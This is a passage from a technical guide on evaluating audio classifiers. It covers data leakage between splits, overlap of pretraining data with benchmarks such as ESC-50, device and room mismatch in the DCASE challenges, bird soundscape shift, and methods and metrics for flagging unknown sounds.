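### Keep related recordings together

After holding out some classes, the tester still has to divide the clips of the known classes between training and test sets. Clips from the same recording, uploader or individual should go in the same set. Otherwise the network can score well by recognising a particular dog or microphone, which inflates the score on known classes and makes the drop to the held-out classes look larger than it is.

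Hashemi and colleagues measured this inflation in two older collections of ship recordings. One of them, VTUAD, consists of one-second clips. A random split puts clips of the same ship's passage in both the training and test sets, and with that split a network was 88.8% accurate across five classes. When the researchers split the collection by vessel and grouped the background noise by day, the same network design was 41.6% accurate. On the other collection, DeepShip, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8%.

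Accuracy fell so far on VTUAD partly because that version of the collection has only 93 vessels, five of them tankers. A network can easily memorise five tankers but can't learn much from them about tankers in general. On a balanced part of UniqueShip, with 3,175 vessels, accuracy fell less, from 82.6% to 66.5%. In further tests, doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by about one.

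Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong network. With plain spectrograms and a random split of UniqueShip, the ViT network was 4.9 points more accurate than the Swin network. With a split by vessel, Swin was 0.4 points more accurate.

Copies of the same recording also cause leakage. In *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training*, Weck and Serra (2023) isolated this effect in SoundDesc, a set of 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound effects archive. The task is to find the recording that matches a written description. An audio-fingerprinting program found 3,601 matching pairs, including excerpts and reprocessed versions. Weck and Serra removed 1,388 training files that had duplicates in the evaluation data, then retrained the network and left the test unchanged.

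The network ranked the right recording first for 31.3% of descriptions before the duplicates were removed and 26.6% after. Removing 1,388 files at random instead lowered the figure only to about 30%, so most of the fall came from losing the duplicates rather than from having less data. For the 648 test recordings that had duplicates, the figure fell from 52.2% to 21.6%.

Weck and Serra then grouped recordings into sessions that shared a date, a recordist and a topic, such as several calls from one camel market. Keeping each session on one side of the split gave a score of 20.4%, compared with 27.3% when only duplicates were kept together. The lower score may mean, as they suggest, that sessions leak information even without duplicates. But the new test also contains whole sessions, so the network has to pick one camel call out of several similar ones, which would be harder even without leakage.

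Grouping works only if the groups correspond to real sources. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) reports an audit of three collections of infant sounds in which no group crossed the split. In one collection, however, each of the 207 clips was its own group, so grouping had no effect. A search for identical files found none in any collection, but a comparison of approximate spectrogram fingerprints found 62 near-duplicate pairs across the splits. For Freesound recordings, grouping by uploader is practical, and FSD50K's official split already keeps each uploader's clips together.

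### Check what the encoder was pretrained on

A careful split keeps the test sounds out of the tester's own training, but if the encoder was pretrained elsewhere, its pretraining data may include the test recordings. *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026) warns biologists who build test sets from public archives about this risk.

Pretraining data can overlap heavily with standard tests. Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Audio*, matched YouTube IDs and file names to find test clips that also appear in WavCaps, a widely used pretraining collection of about 400,000 captioned recordings. They found 173 of AudioCaps' 975 test clips (17.7%) and 638 of Clotho's 1,045 (61.0%). The true figure for Clotho may be higher, because the search would have missed renamed files.

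Where names are missing or unreliable, a tester can search by sound. *EvA* (2026) describes a check of three audio benchmarks against 79,555 training clips. A program found the training clip nearest to each test clip in CLAP's embedding space, and people then checked whether the close matches came from the same recording. They found copies in one benchmark. The close matches in the other two were only similar sounds, so an automatic cutoff alone would have removed valid test clips.

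After finding copies of test recordings in the pretraining data, the tester can drop those recordings from the test, or remove the copies from the pretraining data and retrain the encoder. Neither step ensures that the class is new to the encoder, since the pretraining data may include other recordings of foxes. Searching its labels and captions will find only the recordings where someone mentioned a fox. If the pretraining data is secret, the tester can claim only that the class was absent from the later training.

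### ESC-50 and FoleyBench

ESC-50 is especially vulnerable because its clips come from Freesound, as does much of the audio used to pretrain CLAP and similar networks. Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SONICCAPS* that this overlap may inflate ESC-50 scores, including those of their own networks, so they also tested on FoleyBench, which they describe as fully disjoint from the training data. They did not measure the size of the overlap's effect on ESC-50.

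Dixit, Saito and colleagues (2025) built *FoleyBench* from YouTube and Vimeo videos to test programs that generate sound effects for film. Lahrichi and colleagues sorted its 5,000 clips into 81 categories. The networks they tested are all versions of CLAP. For each clip, a network compared the recording's embedding with the embedding of every category name and chose the closest name.

| Network | ESC-50, % correct | FoleyBench, % correct |
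|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| LAION-CLAP, an earlier public network | 82.1 | 1.3 |
| Trained on AudioCaps and WavCaps | 62.6 | 6.3 |
| Trained on mostly original captions | 68.9 | 8.2 |
| Trained on new captions, one per clip | 65.6 | 9.7 |
| Trained on a mixture of original and new captions | 89.4 | 8.8 |

The quality of FoleyBench's labels also contributes to the gap, alongside contamination. Dixit and colleagues had Google's Gemini model assign each category from a one-line caption and a rough label from YAMNet, without access to the audio at that stage. They also estimate that only 72% of the clips are suitable, meaning that a visible event causes the sound. Some clips have several sound sources but only one accepted category, so a network can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong.

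LAION-CLAP's score of 1.3% is about what guessing would give, which also suggests a problem specific to this test. Lahrichi and colleagues separately tested the networks on commercial sound effects, counting how often the right recording was among the top five for a written description. LAION-CLAP succeeded 23.5% of the time, against 18.1% for the network trained on AudioCaps and WavCaps, yet it did much worse than that network on FoleyBench. A general failure on unfamiliar recordings should have hurt LAION-CLAP on both tests, so it may have had particular trouble with the wording of FoleyBench's categories, which come from a system designed for sound professionals.

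Scores can also differ greatly between tests, even without contamination. Before training their own networks, Yoo and colleagues removed the overlapping clips they had found. One of these networks ranked the right recording first for 39% of AudioCaps descriptions, 19% of Clotho's and 8% of those in MECAT, a set of web videos with no known overlap with WavCaps.

Two networks in the table had the same design and training audio but different captions, which makes them a more useful comparison. The one trained on mostly original captions scored higher on ESC-50 (68.9% vs. 65.6%) and lower on FoleyBench (8.2% vs. 9.7%). Lahrichi and colleagues think the overlap with Freesound probably helped it on ESC-50. This is plausible, but both networks had the same audio, so only the captions can explain the difference, which is just a few points.

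The 82.1% and 89.4% in the table may be too high, but these results do not show by how much. To measure the inflation directly, someone could repeat Weck and Serra's experiment with ESC-50 by removing its clips from the pretraining data, retraining the network, and comparing the drop in score with the drop after removing the same number of random clips.

FoleyBench also doesn't test unseen classes. Its categories include animals and birds, which any large sound library contains, so even if it shared no recordings with the training data, it would still test familiar kinds of sound. Like FoleyBench, AudioSet comes from YouTube, so a tester should compare video IDs before assuming that no recordings overlap.

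### Report the held-out classes separately

Suppose a tester compares two classifiers that can add a label from a written description. The test has 900 clips from known classes and 100 from held-out classes.

| Classifier | Known classes | Held-out classes | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| B | 88% | 60% | 85.2% |

Classifier A has the better overall average, although it is wrong about nine in ten clips from new classes. The average also depends on the tester's choice to use 900 clips from known classes and 100 from new ones. If half the sounds in use came from new classes, A would be right 52.5% of the time and B 74%. Averaging over classes instead of clips would not solve the problem if most of the classes were known.

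A tester who needs a single number can use the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. It is low whenever either accuracy is low, and comes to 18% for A and 71% for B. It still weights known and new sounds equally, which may not suit the application, so the tester should report both accuracies beside it.

The held-out score also needs an uncertainty estimate, which depends heavily on the number of held-out classes. A hundred clips from two classes provide little evidence of how the classifier will perform on a third. The same problem arises with individual ships. When Hashemi and colleagues repeated the VTUAD test with five random splits, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 percentage points. With five splits by vessel, it was 6.9 points, because accuracy depended on which ships were in the test.

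A tester should therefore repeat the experiment with different groups of classes held out, as Ash did with five groups, and report the score for each class. A single group might contain only sounds that closely resemble known ones, such as yips when the training data has many barks. Its score would then be a poor predictor of how the classifier handles a sound unlike the known ones, such as a theremin.

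## Testing known sounds in new places and on new microphones

When a dog barks in a tiled stairwell, the correct label, "bark", is on a bark detector's list. In Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, λ can be small here, because a single classifier could be right about both the training recordings and the new ones. The risk comes from *d*, the difference between the two sources, much of which comes from the equipment and the room.

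### What a microphone or a room does to a spectrogram

Every microphone picks up some frequencies better than others. If a cheap one captures only a tenth of the energy in one band, it lowers every cell in the matching row of the spectrogram by 10 decibels. A microphone with a fixed response therefore shifts each row by its own constant, whatever the sound. Many devices also compress loud passages automatically, which makes the shift vary over time.

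In open air, each doubling of distance lowers a sound by about 6 decibels at all frequencies. Air also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so a distant bark is duller as well as quieter. The background doesn't get quieter as the bark gets farther away. Energies add before the program takes the logarithm, so the louder of two sounds almost completely determines the value of a cell. If the bark contributes 60 decibels and traffic 40, the cell reads 60.04. With traffic at 70 decibels, it reads 70.4, so the bark adds only 0.4 decibels.

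Reverberation smears the sound along the time axis. In a stairwell, echoes can last a second or more, which is about a hundred slices of the spectrogram. The bark still has a sharp start, but echoes may fill the silence between two barks.

An engineer who knows the microphone's response can undo most of its effect by subtracting a constant from each row of the log spectrogram. Traffic noise is harder to remove. Conditions can also change the sound at its source. For example, the pitch of a mosquito's flight tone varies with temperature, according to BioDCASE, a challenge on animal sounds that tests mosquito classifiers on unfamiliar places and devices.

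### Shortcuts

Training rewards any cue that predicts the label. Suppose all the barks in a library came from dog owners' phones, and all the vacuum cleaners from a studio. The phone's pattern of raised and lowered rows then predicts "bark" as well as the bark itself does, and it is easier to learn because it appears in every slice. A network that relies on this shortcut may label a vacuum cleaner recorded on a phone as "bark". A test on held-out clips from the same library won't reveal the problem, because those clips have the same link between phone and label. The tester has to break the link by recording every class on every device, or by exchanging the backgrounds of clips, as the SpurAudio benchmark does.

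A network can also fail in new conditions without having learned a shortcut. It may recognise barks by the burst of high frequencies at their start, which is a real feature of barks, but a closed door will remove that burst. The pattern of errors helps to tell the two faults apart. If the network relies on a shortcut, its errors depend on the device or background. For example, it may tend to label anything recorded on a phone as "bark". If it has only lost a cue, it misses barks but doesn't mistake other sounds for them.

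### Seven years of new devices at DCASE

DCASE, the yearly challenge in sound recognition, tested classifiers on mismatched devices in every edition from 2019 to 2025. The task was to recognise ten kinds of place, such as an airport, a tram or a park, from a short recording. The average spectrum probably matters more for recognising a place than for recognising a single sound such as a bark, so the size of the accuracy losses may not carry over to other sounds.

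According to DCASE, recordists in 12 European cities carried four devices that recorded at the same time: a pair of microphones worn in the ears, a Samsung phone, an iPhone and a GoPro action camera. The device therefore reveals little about the scene, so a drop in accuracy on a new device is unlikely to come from the classifier having linked devices to scene labels.

In 2019 the training data had 40 hours from the in-ear microphones, three hours from each phone and none from the GoPro. Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2019) report in *Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2019 Challenge* that the winning entry was right 80.8% of the time on the in-ear microphones and 75.3% on the phones, but only 38.6% on the GoPro. The second-placed team's entry was almost as accurate on the known devices and was right 65.2% of the time on the GoPro. It still came second because the ranking counted only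 the phones.

The winning team used *spectrum correction*. It worked out from the simultaneous recordings how much each device raised or lowered each frequency relative to the average of the two phones, and corrected for it. This needs matched recordings from every device, and the training data had none from the GoPro. The second-placed team penalised large weights heavily, cropped clips at random and used *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two clips and their labels. It reported no special treatment of the devices.

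One unknown device is too few to support firm conclusions, so the organisers added simulated devices in 2020. *Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* (Heittola, Mesaros and Virtanen, 2020) describes the method. The organisers applied the *impulse responses* of various mobile devices to the in-ear recordings and then compressed the loudness. An impulse response records how a device responds to a very short click, which captures the device's effect on every frequency. The training data included some of the simulated devices, and the others appeared only in the test.

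| Edition | Clip length | Entry | Known devices | Unknown devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 s | Winner | 75.3% (phones only) | 38.6% (GoPro only) |
| 2019 | 10 s | Second team | 74.9% (phones only) | 65.2% (GoPro only) |
| 2020 | 10 s | Winner | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| 2020 | 10 s | Organisers' baseline | 63.1% | 37.2% |
| 2025 | 1 s | Winner | 64.1% | 56.2% |
| 2025 | 1 s | Organisers' baseline | 55.4% | 49.0% |

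The 2020 baseline, which did nothing about device mismatch, lost 26 points on unknown devices, while the winner lost fewer than four. Later editions made the task harder in other ways. In 2021 the organisers limited networks to 128 kilobytes. *Low-complexity acoustic scene classification for multi-device audio* (Martín-Morató, Heittola and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap of almost three points for the winner and almost ten for the tenth-placed team. In 2022 the organisers shortened the clips from ten seconds to one. *Low-complexity acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2022 Challenge* (Martín-Morató, Paissan and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of generally about ten points and attributes most of the fall in overall accuracy to the shorter clips. The 2025 scores therefore don't show that methods got worse after 2020.

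New cities have mostly hurt accuracy less than new devices have. The 2025 winner did slightly better in new cities (62.1%) than in familiar ones (61.4%), but the 2019 winner of a separate contest, which used only the in-ear microphones, fell from 86.7% in familiar cities to 77.9% in new ones. Each contest had only two new cities, all large and European, so this is weak evidence about new places in general.

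### Filtered recordings and a real camera

DCASE (2025) reports the 2025 results for each device, which shows the gap in more detail. The simulated devices, made by filtering and compressing recordings, serve as a *corruption test*, in which the tester alters clean recordings in a known way and changes nothing else. The GoPro results show how classifiers perform on a real device of an unfamiliar type.

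| 2025 entry | In-ear | Phones | Simulated, known | Simulated, new | GoPro (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 70.6% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 47.5% |
| Fourth-placed team | 69.3% | 61.1% | 57.8% | 57.3% | 51.7% |
| Baseline | 64.8% | 58.6% | 50.1% | 49.4% | 47.5% |

The fourth-placed team's accuracy fell by half a point with a new filter. The winner's fell by three points, mainly because it had done so well on the known devices. The organisers revealed which known device had made each recording, and the winner had a separately tuned network for each one. The fourth-placed team used one network for everything and equalled the winner's 56.2% across all the unknown devices. A small gap between known and unknown devices is therefore not good in itself. One entry from another team had a gap of only 0.7 points because its accuracy on known devices was poor, at 54.8%.

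The winner beat the baseline by nine points on new simulated devices but only matched it on the GoPro. Martín-Morató and colleagues had already noticed in 2021 that the GoPro caused most of the trouble with unknown devices. They suggest this is because makers of phones and tablets pay closer attention to sound quality than makers of action cameras do. All the simulated-device recordings began as in-ear recordings and went through the same two steps, so a network can learn to handle that kind of change and still fail on a device that alters sound in some other way. A tester who relies on simulation should keep at least one real, dissimilar device for the final test and report its score separately.

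### What each remedy assumes

All the usual remedies involve a guess about how the new recordings will differ, and they tend to work when the guess is right.

*Augmentation* means randomly altering the training clips so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) lists Freq-MixStyle as one of the most common methods in the 2023 and 2024 editions. For each row of a clip's spectrogram, Freq-MixStyle replaces the average level and the spread over time with a blend of that clip's values and another clip's. A microphone mostly shifts whole rows, so this resembles swapping microphones between clips. The method relies on new devices differing from the known ones in roughly the way the training clips differ from each other. It doesn't address echoes, and it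 may blur real cues such as the low rumble of a bus, which is also a pattern of rows.

An engineer can make a more specific guess about the new microphone or room by applying impulse responses to the training clips. The impulse response of a stairwell, for example, turns a clean bark into one heard from a particular spot on the stairs. This assumes that the device or room acts as a fixed filter, and that the collection of impulse responses includes one similar to that of the device or room where the classifier will be used. Of the 11 teams that beat the 2025 baseline, six trained with impulse responses. Their best entries averaged 47.9% on the GoPro, against 46.5% for the other five teams. The teams differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the method is useless, but there is no sign that it solved the GoPro problem.

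Using real recordings from elsewhere takes less guesswork. The 2025 winner first trained its networks on CochlScene, a collection of 76,115 clips that volunteers, most of them in Korea, recorded in 13 kinds of place. Schmid and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 3.4 and 6.1 percentage points but did little or nothing for two larger transformers.

If the engineer already has the new device, they can record the same sounds on it and an old one simultaneously. *Exploiting Parallel Audio Recordings to Enforce Device Invariance* (2019) describes training a network to produce the same internal values for both recordings, which need no labels. A related method, domain-adversarial training, adds a second output that predicts the device, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. It assumes that an encoder that removes the differences between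 known devices will also remove those of a new one. In 2021, the team that used this method had the widest performance gap between known and unknown devices among the ten best teams, and Martín-Morató and colleagues concluded that mixup worked better.

### Adapting at the time of use

Other methods adjust the classifier during use to suit the recordings it receives. In the simplest, which the 2025 organisers allowed, the device is identified to the program, which loads a network tuned for it. In the development test, this raised the baseline's accuracy on the iPhone from 54.2% to 59.1%, but raised its average over all nine devices only from 50.7% to 51.9%. Recordings from unknown devices still went to the general network, which the tuning had not changed.

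A program has to infer the recording device if it isn't given that information. DCASE (2026) has no scene task with new devices, but one of its seven tasks tests this ability on ten ordinary sounds, including barks, alarms and footsteps. *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network learns the sounds from three sources of recordings, one after another, without access to the earlier recordings. At test time, the network isn't given the source of each clip.

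Their baseline shares its main filters across all three sources but has a separate set of *batch normalisation* layers for each. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard range, so they can compensate for differences in level and frequency balance. For each test clip, the program tries every set and uses the one that gives the most certain answer, with probabilities concentrated on the fewest labels.

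| Test clips from | Program chooses the layers | Correct layers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Second source | 59.0% | 70.6% |
| Third source | 46.1% | 56.9% |

Choosing the layers by certainty lowered the score by about 11 points on each source. The program often picked the first source's layers, and Casciotti and colleagues suspect that it favoured them because the shared filters were trained only on that source. Softmax confidence is again an unreliable guide, because the most certain answer may not come from the layers that suit the recording. The method also assumes that each clip comes from one of the three known sources, so it would still assign one of the three sets of layers to a clip from a fourth.

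Another approach is to recalculate the averages in these layers from the incoming recordings, which requires no labels or list of known devices. It relies on the mix of sounds staying roughly the same while the conditions change. If the bark detector picks up only traffic for a night, the new averages will reflect the traffic as much as the microphone, and the adjustment may make the next bark harder to recognise.

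### Birds, from aimed microphones to the whole forest

Bird monitoring combines most of these changes. People who upload recordings to Xeno-Canto, a public archive of bird sounds, usually point a directional microphone at one bird. Ecologists who monitor a forest leave a microphone in one place for long periods, and it picks up near and distant birds from every direction, along with wind, rain and insects. Ecologists would prefer to train classifiers on recordings like these, but they are expensive to label and come from few places.

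*BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this mismatch. Its training set has about 520,000 recordings from Xeno-Canto, which total more than 6,800 hours and cover nearly 10,000 species. Its test set has over 400 hours of soundscapes from eight monitoring projects, in which annotators marked the times of about 170,000 calls. Rauch and colleagues criticise earlier studies that trained and tested on Xeno-Canto clips, because such a test leaves out the change from clips to soundscapes, which matters in the field.

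The training labels are less detailed than the test labels. They give the main species in a recording but usually not when it calls, and a second bird may be singing in the background. In the test, the classifier must name several species whose calls overlap. BirdSet therefore measures the combined effect of distance, noise, equipment and overlap, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

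Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, tried a remedy that makes no attempt to imitate forests or microphones. For each test site, they trained only on Xeno-Canto recordings of the species in that site's test, so unseen classes played no part in the results. *Adversarial training* then adds these steps for each training clip:

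1. Calculate, for every cell of the spectrogram, whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse.
2. Move every cell a small fixed amount in the harmful direction. The amount was 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the cell values.
3. Penalise the network both for errors on the original clip and for any difference between its answers to the original and the altered clip.

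They also disturbed the network's weights during training, so that the trained network would be less sensitive to small changes. A second version of the method chose alterations that changed the embedding, rather than the answer, as much as possible. All the networks, including those with ordinary training, also had the usual augmentation, so any gain is beyond what that augmentation provides.

The score was mean average precision, calculated for each species and then averaged. Over seven test sites, the main version raised the score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares parts of the spectrogram with learned examples. The embedding version reached 0.39 and 0.41, respectively. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came at a site with heavy noise and many overlapping calls. At the easiest site, where ordinary training already scored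 0.68, scores barely improved, and at another site the standard network did slightly worse.

Heinrich and colleagues also found that sites whose recordings differed more from the training data tended to gain more from the method. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the embedding version and 0.43 for the main version. With only seven sites, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, so the pattern may be due to chance. They don't establish why the method works. One plausible reason is that it stops the network from relying on faint details that identify a species in a close, clean recording but vanish at a distance.

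The gains are useful because the method adds no computation once the classifier is running, although training takes longer. But at a score of 0.42, most of the problem remains unsolved. Both networks use the same encoder design, and Heinrich and colleagues caution that the best settings may differ for machine sounds or city scenes.

They also tested the networks on noise designed to mislead them, using a stronger, ten-step search for harmful changes. Their robustness score is 1 when the noise does no harm. When the noise could change each cell by at most 0.01, the example-based network scored 0.03 after ordinary training and 0.15 after adversarial training. At 0.05, half the amount used in training, every network scored below 0.01. Wind and rain aren't designed to do the most harm, so a network can fail this test and still improve in the forest, as these did. The attacks therefore can't replace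 a test with natural noise, and Heinrich and colleagues leave echoes, differences between sensors and changing background noise to future field studies. Until someone runs those, an engineer can add rain, echo or the effect of distance to clean clips, one at a time and in increasing amounts, and record where accuracy starts to fall.

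## Making a classifier report that a sound is unknown

*Open-set recognition* is the task of labelling sounds from known classes and reporting all other sounds, such as the fox in the courtyard, as unknown.

*Open-Set Acoustic Scene Classification with Deep Convolutional Autoencoders* (Wilkinghoff and Kurth, 2019) splits the task into two probabilities. The probability that a clip is a bark equals the probability that it belongs to any known class, multiplied by the probability that it is a bark given that it does. If these are 60% and 90%, the clip has a 54% chance of being a bark. Softmax estimates only the second probability. An open-set method has to supply something like the first, often without any recordings of the sounds it should reject.

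### Four signs of novelty

The most common method puts a threshold on the top softmax score. With a threshold of 0.7, a classifier reports a clip as unknown if no label scores at least 0.7. Low confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty, because the top score can be high for an unfamiliar sound and low for a clip that contains two known ones.

*OpenMax*, a method from image recognition, checks whether the whole pattern of raw scores is typical of the chosen label. Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, tested a version that works roughly as follows:

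1. For each class, average the raw scores of the training clips that the network labelled correctly. Barks might average 8 for bark, 1 for siren and 0 for rain.
2. Measure how far each of these clips lies from its class average, and fit a curve called a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
3. For a new clip, use the curve to estimate the probability that the clip is too far from the average to belong to the class. Lower that label's raw score accordingly, and give the amount removed to an extra label, "unknown".
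4. Apply softmax to all the labels, including "unknown".

Suppose a theremin recording gets a raw score of 4 for bark and 1 and 0.5 for the other two classes. Softmax gives bark a probability of 93%, but OpenMax may reject the recording as unknown because real barks usually score 8. OpenMax may also reject a hoarse dog because its scores are unusual, and it will accept a fox whose raw scores match a typical dog's.

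An *autoencoder* is a network that turns a spectrogram into an internal code and tries to rebuild the spectrogram from it. If engineers train it only on known sounds, it should rebuild those well and other sounds badly, so they treat a large rebuilding error as a sign that a sound is unknown. Wilkinghoff and Kurth trained a separate autoencoder for each of ten kinds of place. The autoencoder for parks should be able to rebuild birdsong, but the one for underground trains should not.

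This sign is misleading when an autoencoder copies too well. The middle layer of Wilkinghoff and Kurth's design holds 225,280 numbers, about eight times as many as the spectrogram, so it does not have to discard what is unusual about a new sound. To prevent perfect copying, they relied partly on a final layer that cannot output negative numbers.

A *class-conditioned autoencoder* receives a label as well as a spectrogram. Kwiatkowska and colleagues trained one to rebuild each clip when given the right label, and to output a blank grid of zeros when given a wrong one. A separate classifier picks a label, the autoencoder rebuilds the clip with that label, and the program reports "unknown" if the error exceeds 0.3. If a fox call gets the label "bark", the autoencoder should fail to rebuild it. But it was trained only on known sounds, so it never learned what to output for a fox call. An unknown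 clip can also pass as known when the output is blank. They had rescaled the spectrograms so that zero meant the average level in each band, so a clip close to those averages has a small error.

The remaining method labels a sound unknown when its embedding is far from the nearest training embeddings, as in Bukhsh and Saeed's tests on vocal sounds. It doesn't require training a new network. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) applies it to the related task of detecting abnormal sounds, using OpenL3 and several other public encoders without fine-tuning. The method fails when the encoder places an unknown sound among the known ones, as happened with the pictures of dogs and cats.

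Engineers can try to leave more empty space between the embeddings of known classes, so that unknown sounds are easier to separate from them. *Open set classification of sound event* (You, Wu and Lee, 2024) added two penalties to the usual training. One pulls each clip's embedding towards the centre of its class, and the other also pushes different classes apart. This may make it harder to add new classes later, since the experiments on neural collapse found that layers with tighter clusters were worse for learning them.

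All four signs can also respond to a new microphone or room, so any of these methods may reject the bark in the stairwell.

### Scoring a classifier that can answer "unknown"

A stricter threshold catches more unknown sounds but also rejects more known ones, so testers need to measure both effects. AUROC summarises the trade-off over every possible threshold. For each threshold, the tester plots the share of known clips accepted against the share of unknown clips accepted, and AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. It also equals the share of known–unknown pairs in which the known clip scores higher. If three known clips score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown clips score 0.6 and 0.3, the known clip scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

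AUROC doesn't depend on how common unknown sounds are, which makes it useful for comparing methods. But it averages performance over all thresholds, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at the one threshold an engineer has to pick. It also doesn't measure whether the accepted clips get the right labels.

*Weighted accuracy* scores the final answers:

weighted accuracy = *w* × (accuracy on known sounds) + (1 − *w*) × (share of unknown sounds reported as unknown)

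Suppose a closed-set classifier labels 80% of known clips correctly. It gets every unknown clip wrong, so with *w* = 0.5 it scores 40%. If adding a threshold lowers its accuracy on known clips to 68% but lets it mark 55% of unknown clips as unknown, the score rises to 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 55 = 61.5%.

A program that answers "unknown" to every clip would also beat the closed-set classifier, with a score of 50%. The score depends on *w*, and at *w* = 0.5 it equals the share of right answers only if half of all sounds are unknown. With these numbers, the threshold increases the share of right answers only if more than about 18% of sounds are unknown. Below that, the threshold might still be worthwhile if missing an unknown sound is much worse than rejecting a bark.

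The harmonic mean would be zero for a program that always answers "unknown". *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) uses the harmonic mean as the main score for a ship classifier and reports the share of known clips wrongly rejected as unknown.

### False alarms when unknown sounds are rare

In the example, the threshold turned correct answers into "unknown" for 12% of known clips, so it rejects at least 12% of them. Each rejection of a known clip is a false alarm. The table shows what happens with 10,000 clips.

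| Share of clips that are unknown | Unknown clips reported | Known clips reported as unknown | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,750 | at least 600 | at least 18% |
| 10% | 550 | at least 1,080 | at least 66% |
| 1% | 55 | at least 1,188 | at least 96% |

The classifier and threshold are the same in every row. If only one clip in a hundred is unknown, someone checking the alarms will hear more than 20 known sounds for every unknown one.

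A better detector reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. On the machine recordings, the method of Hofmann and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.929 and accepted 22% of unknown clips while accepting 95% of known ones. If 1% of 10,000 clips were unknown, it would raise about 78 true alarms and 495 false ones, so 86% of its alarms would be false. To reduce that share to half, it would have to reject fewer than 1% of known clips while still catching as many unknown ones.

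### The 2019 contest on unknown places

The best-known public comparison of these methods on audio is Task 1C of the 2019 DCASE challenge. Programs had to identify which of ten kinds of place a clip was recorded in, or report that it came from somewhere else. The ten kinds were the same as in the contest on new devices, and all the recordings came from the in-ear microphones.

The organisers supplied 14,400 clips of the ten places and 1,450 clips of other places, including beaches and offices. The final test used different unknown places. The organisers warned that the supplied examples allowed "only limited generalization" and encouraged teams to find more data, but Mesaros and colleagues report that few did.

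The ranking used weighted accuracy with *w* = 0.5. Wilkinghoff and Kurth, who came third, report both parts of the score for the leading entries. The table's last two columns, calculated from those parts, show how other ways of scoring would have changed the results.

| Entry | Known places | Unknown places | Official score | Harmonic mean | Right answers if 10% of clips were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
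| Winner | 53.1% | 81.8% | 67.4% | 64.4% | 56.0% |
| Second | 59.5% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 64.1% | 60.5% |
| Third | 48.9% | 75.2% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 51.5% |
| Fourth | 35.7% | 86.9% | 61.3% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Fifth | 81.7% | 35.8% | 58.8% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | 55.9% | 39.2% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% |
| Always "unknown" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The baseline, which used sigmoid outputs and a threshold of 0.5, scored lower than a program that labels every clip "unknown". The winner used a threshold of 0.4 on its output probabilities and misclassified nearly half of the clips from known places. If 10% of clips were unknown, the fifth-placed entry would classify far more clips correctly than any of the others. It would stay ahead of the winner until unknown clips made up about 38% of the total.

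Some teams tuned their systems to the scoring rule. According to Mesaros and colleagues, the fourth-placed team noted that the rule favours aggressive rejection, so it set its threshold very high. One of its entries recognised 91% of the unknown clips as unknown but labelled only 30% of the known ones correctly. Only six of the 20 systems, including the baseline, did better on known places than on unknown ones.

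A higher rejection rate can leave the overall score almost unchanged, as it did for Wilkinghoff and Kurth's entry. Ten autoencoders each rebuilt the clip, and a simple classifier used their errors to decide whether the clip was known. When Wilkinghoff and Kurth added versions of the network that analysed the steady and abrupt parts of the sound separately, the share of unknown clips caught rose from 69.7% to 75.2%. But accuracy on known places fell from 54.0% to 48.9%, so the score rose only from 61.9% to 62.1%.

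After the contest, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared three methods using the same small classifier. Without the option to reject clips, this classifier labelled 71.5% of known clips correctly. None of the versions in this table was trained on examples of unknown places.

| Method | Known places | Unknown places | Weighted accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold of 0.5 | 63.8% | 35.9% | 49.9% | 0.687 |
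| Softmax threshold of 0.7 | 45.8% | 76.2% | 61.0% | 0.687 |
| OpenMax | 46.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 0.711 |
| Class-conditioned autoencoder | 60.2% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 0.855 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubled the share of unknown clips detected, so the choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of method. OpenMax had a slightly better AUROC than the softmax threshold, but at about the same accuracy on known places, its detection rate for unknown places was 15 percentage points lower.

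The autoencoder was clearly the best of the three. Its weighted accuracy rose slightly, to 66.0%, when its training data also included some unknown places. This is not comparable with the contest winner's 67.4%, because the organisers never released the labels of the final test, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the test portion of the development data. The autoencoder also had about 1.4 million adjustable weights, compared with 70,000 for the classifier, so some of its advantage may come from its larger size. The researchers set the autoencoder's threshold by hand, and other data might need a different one.

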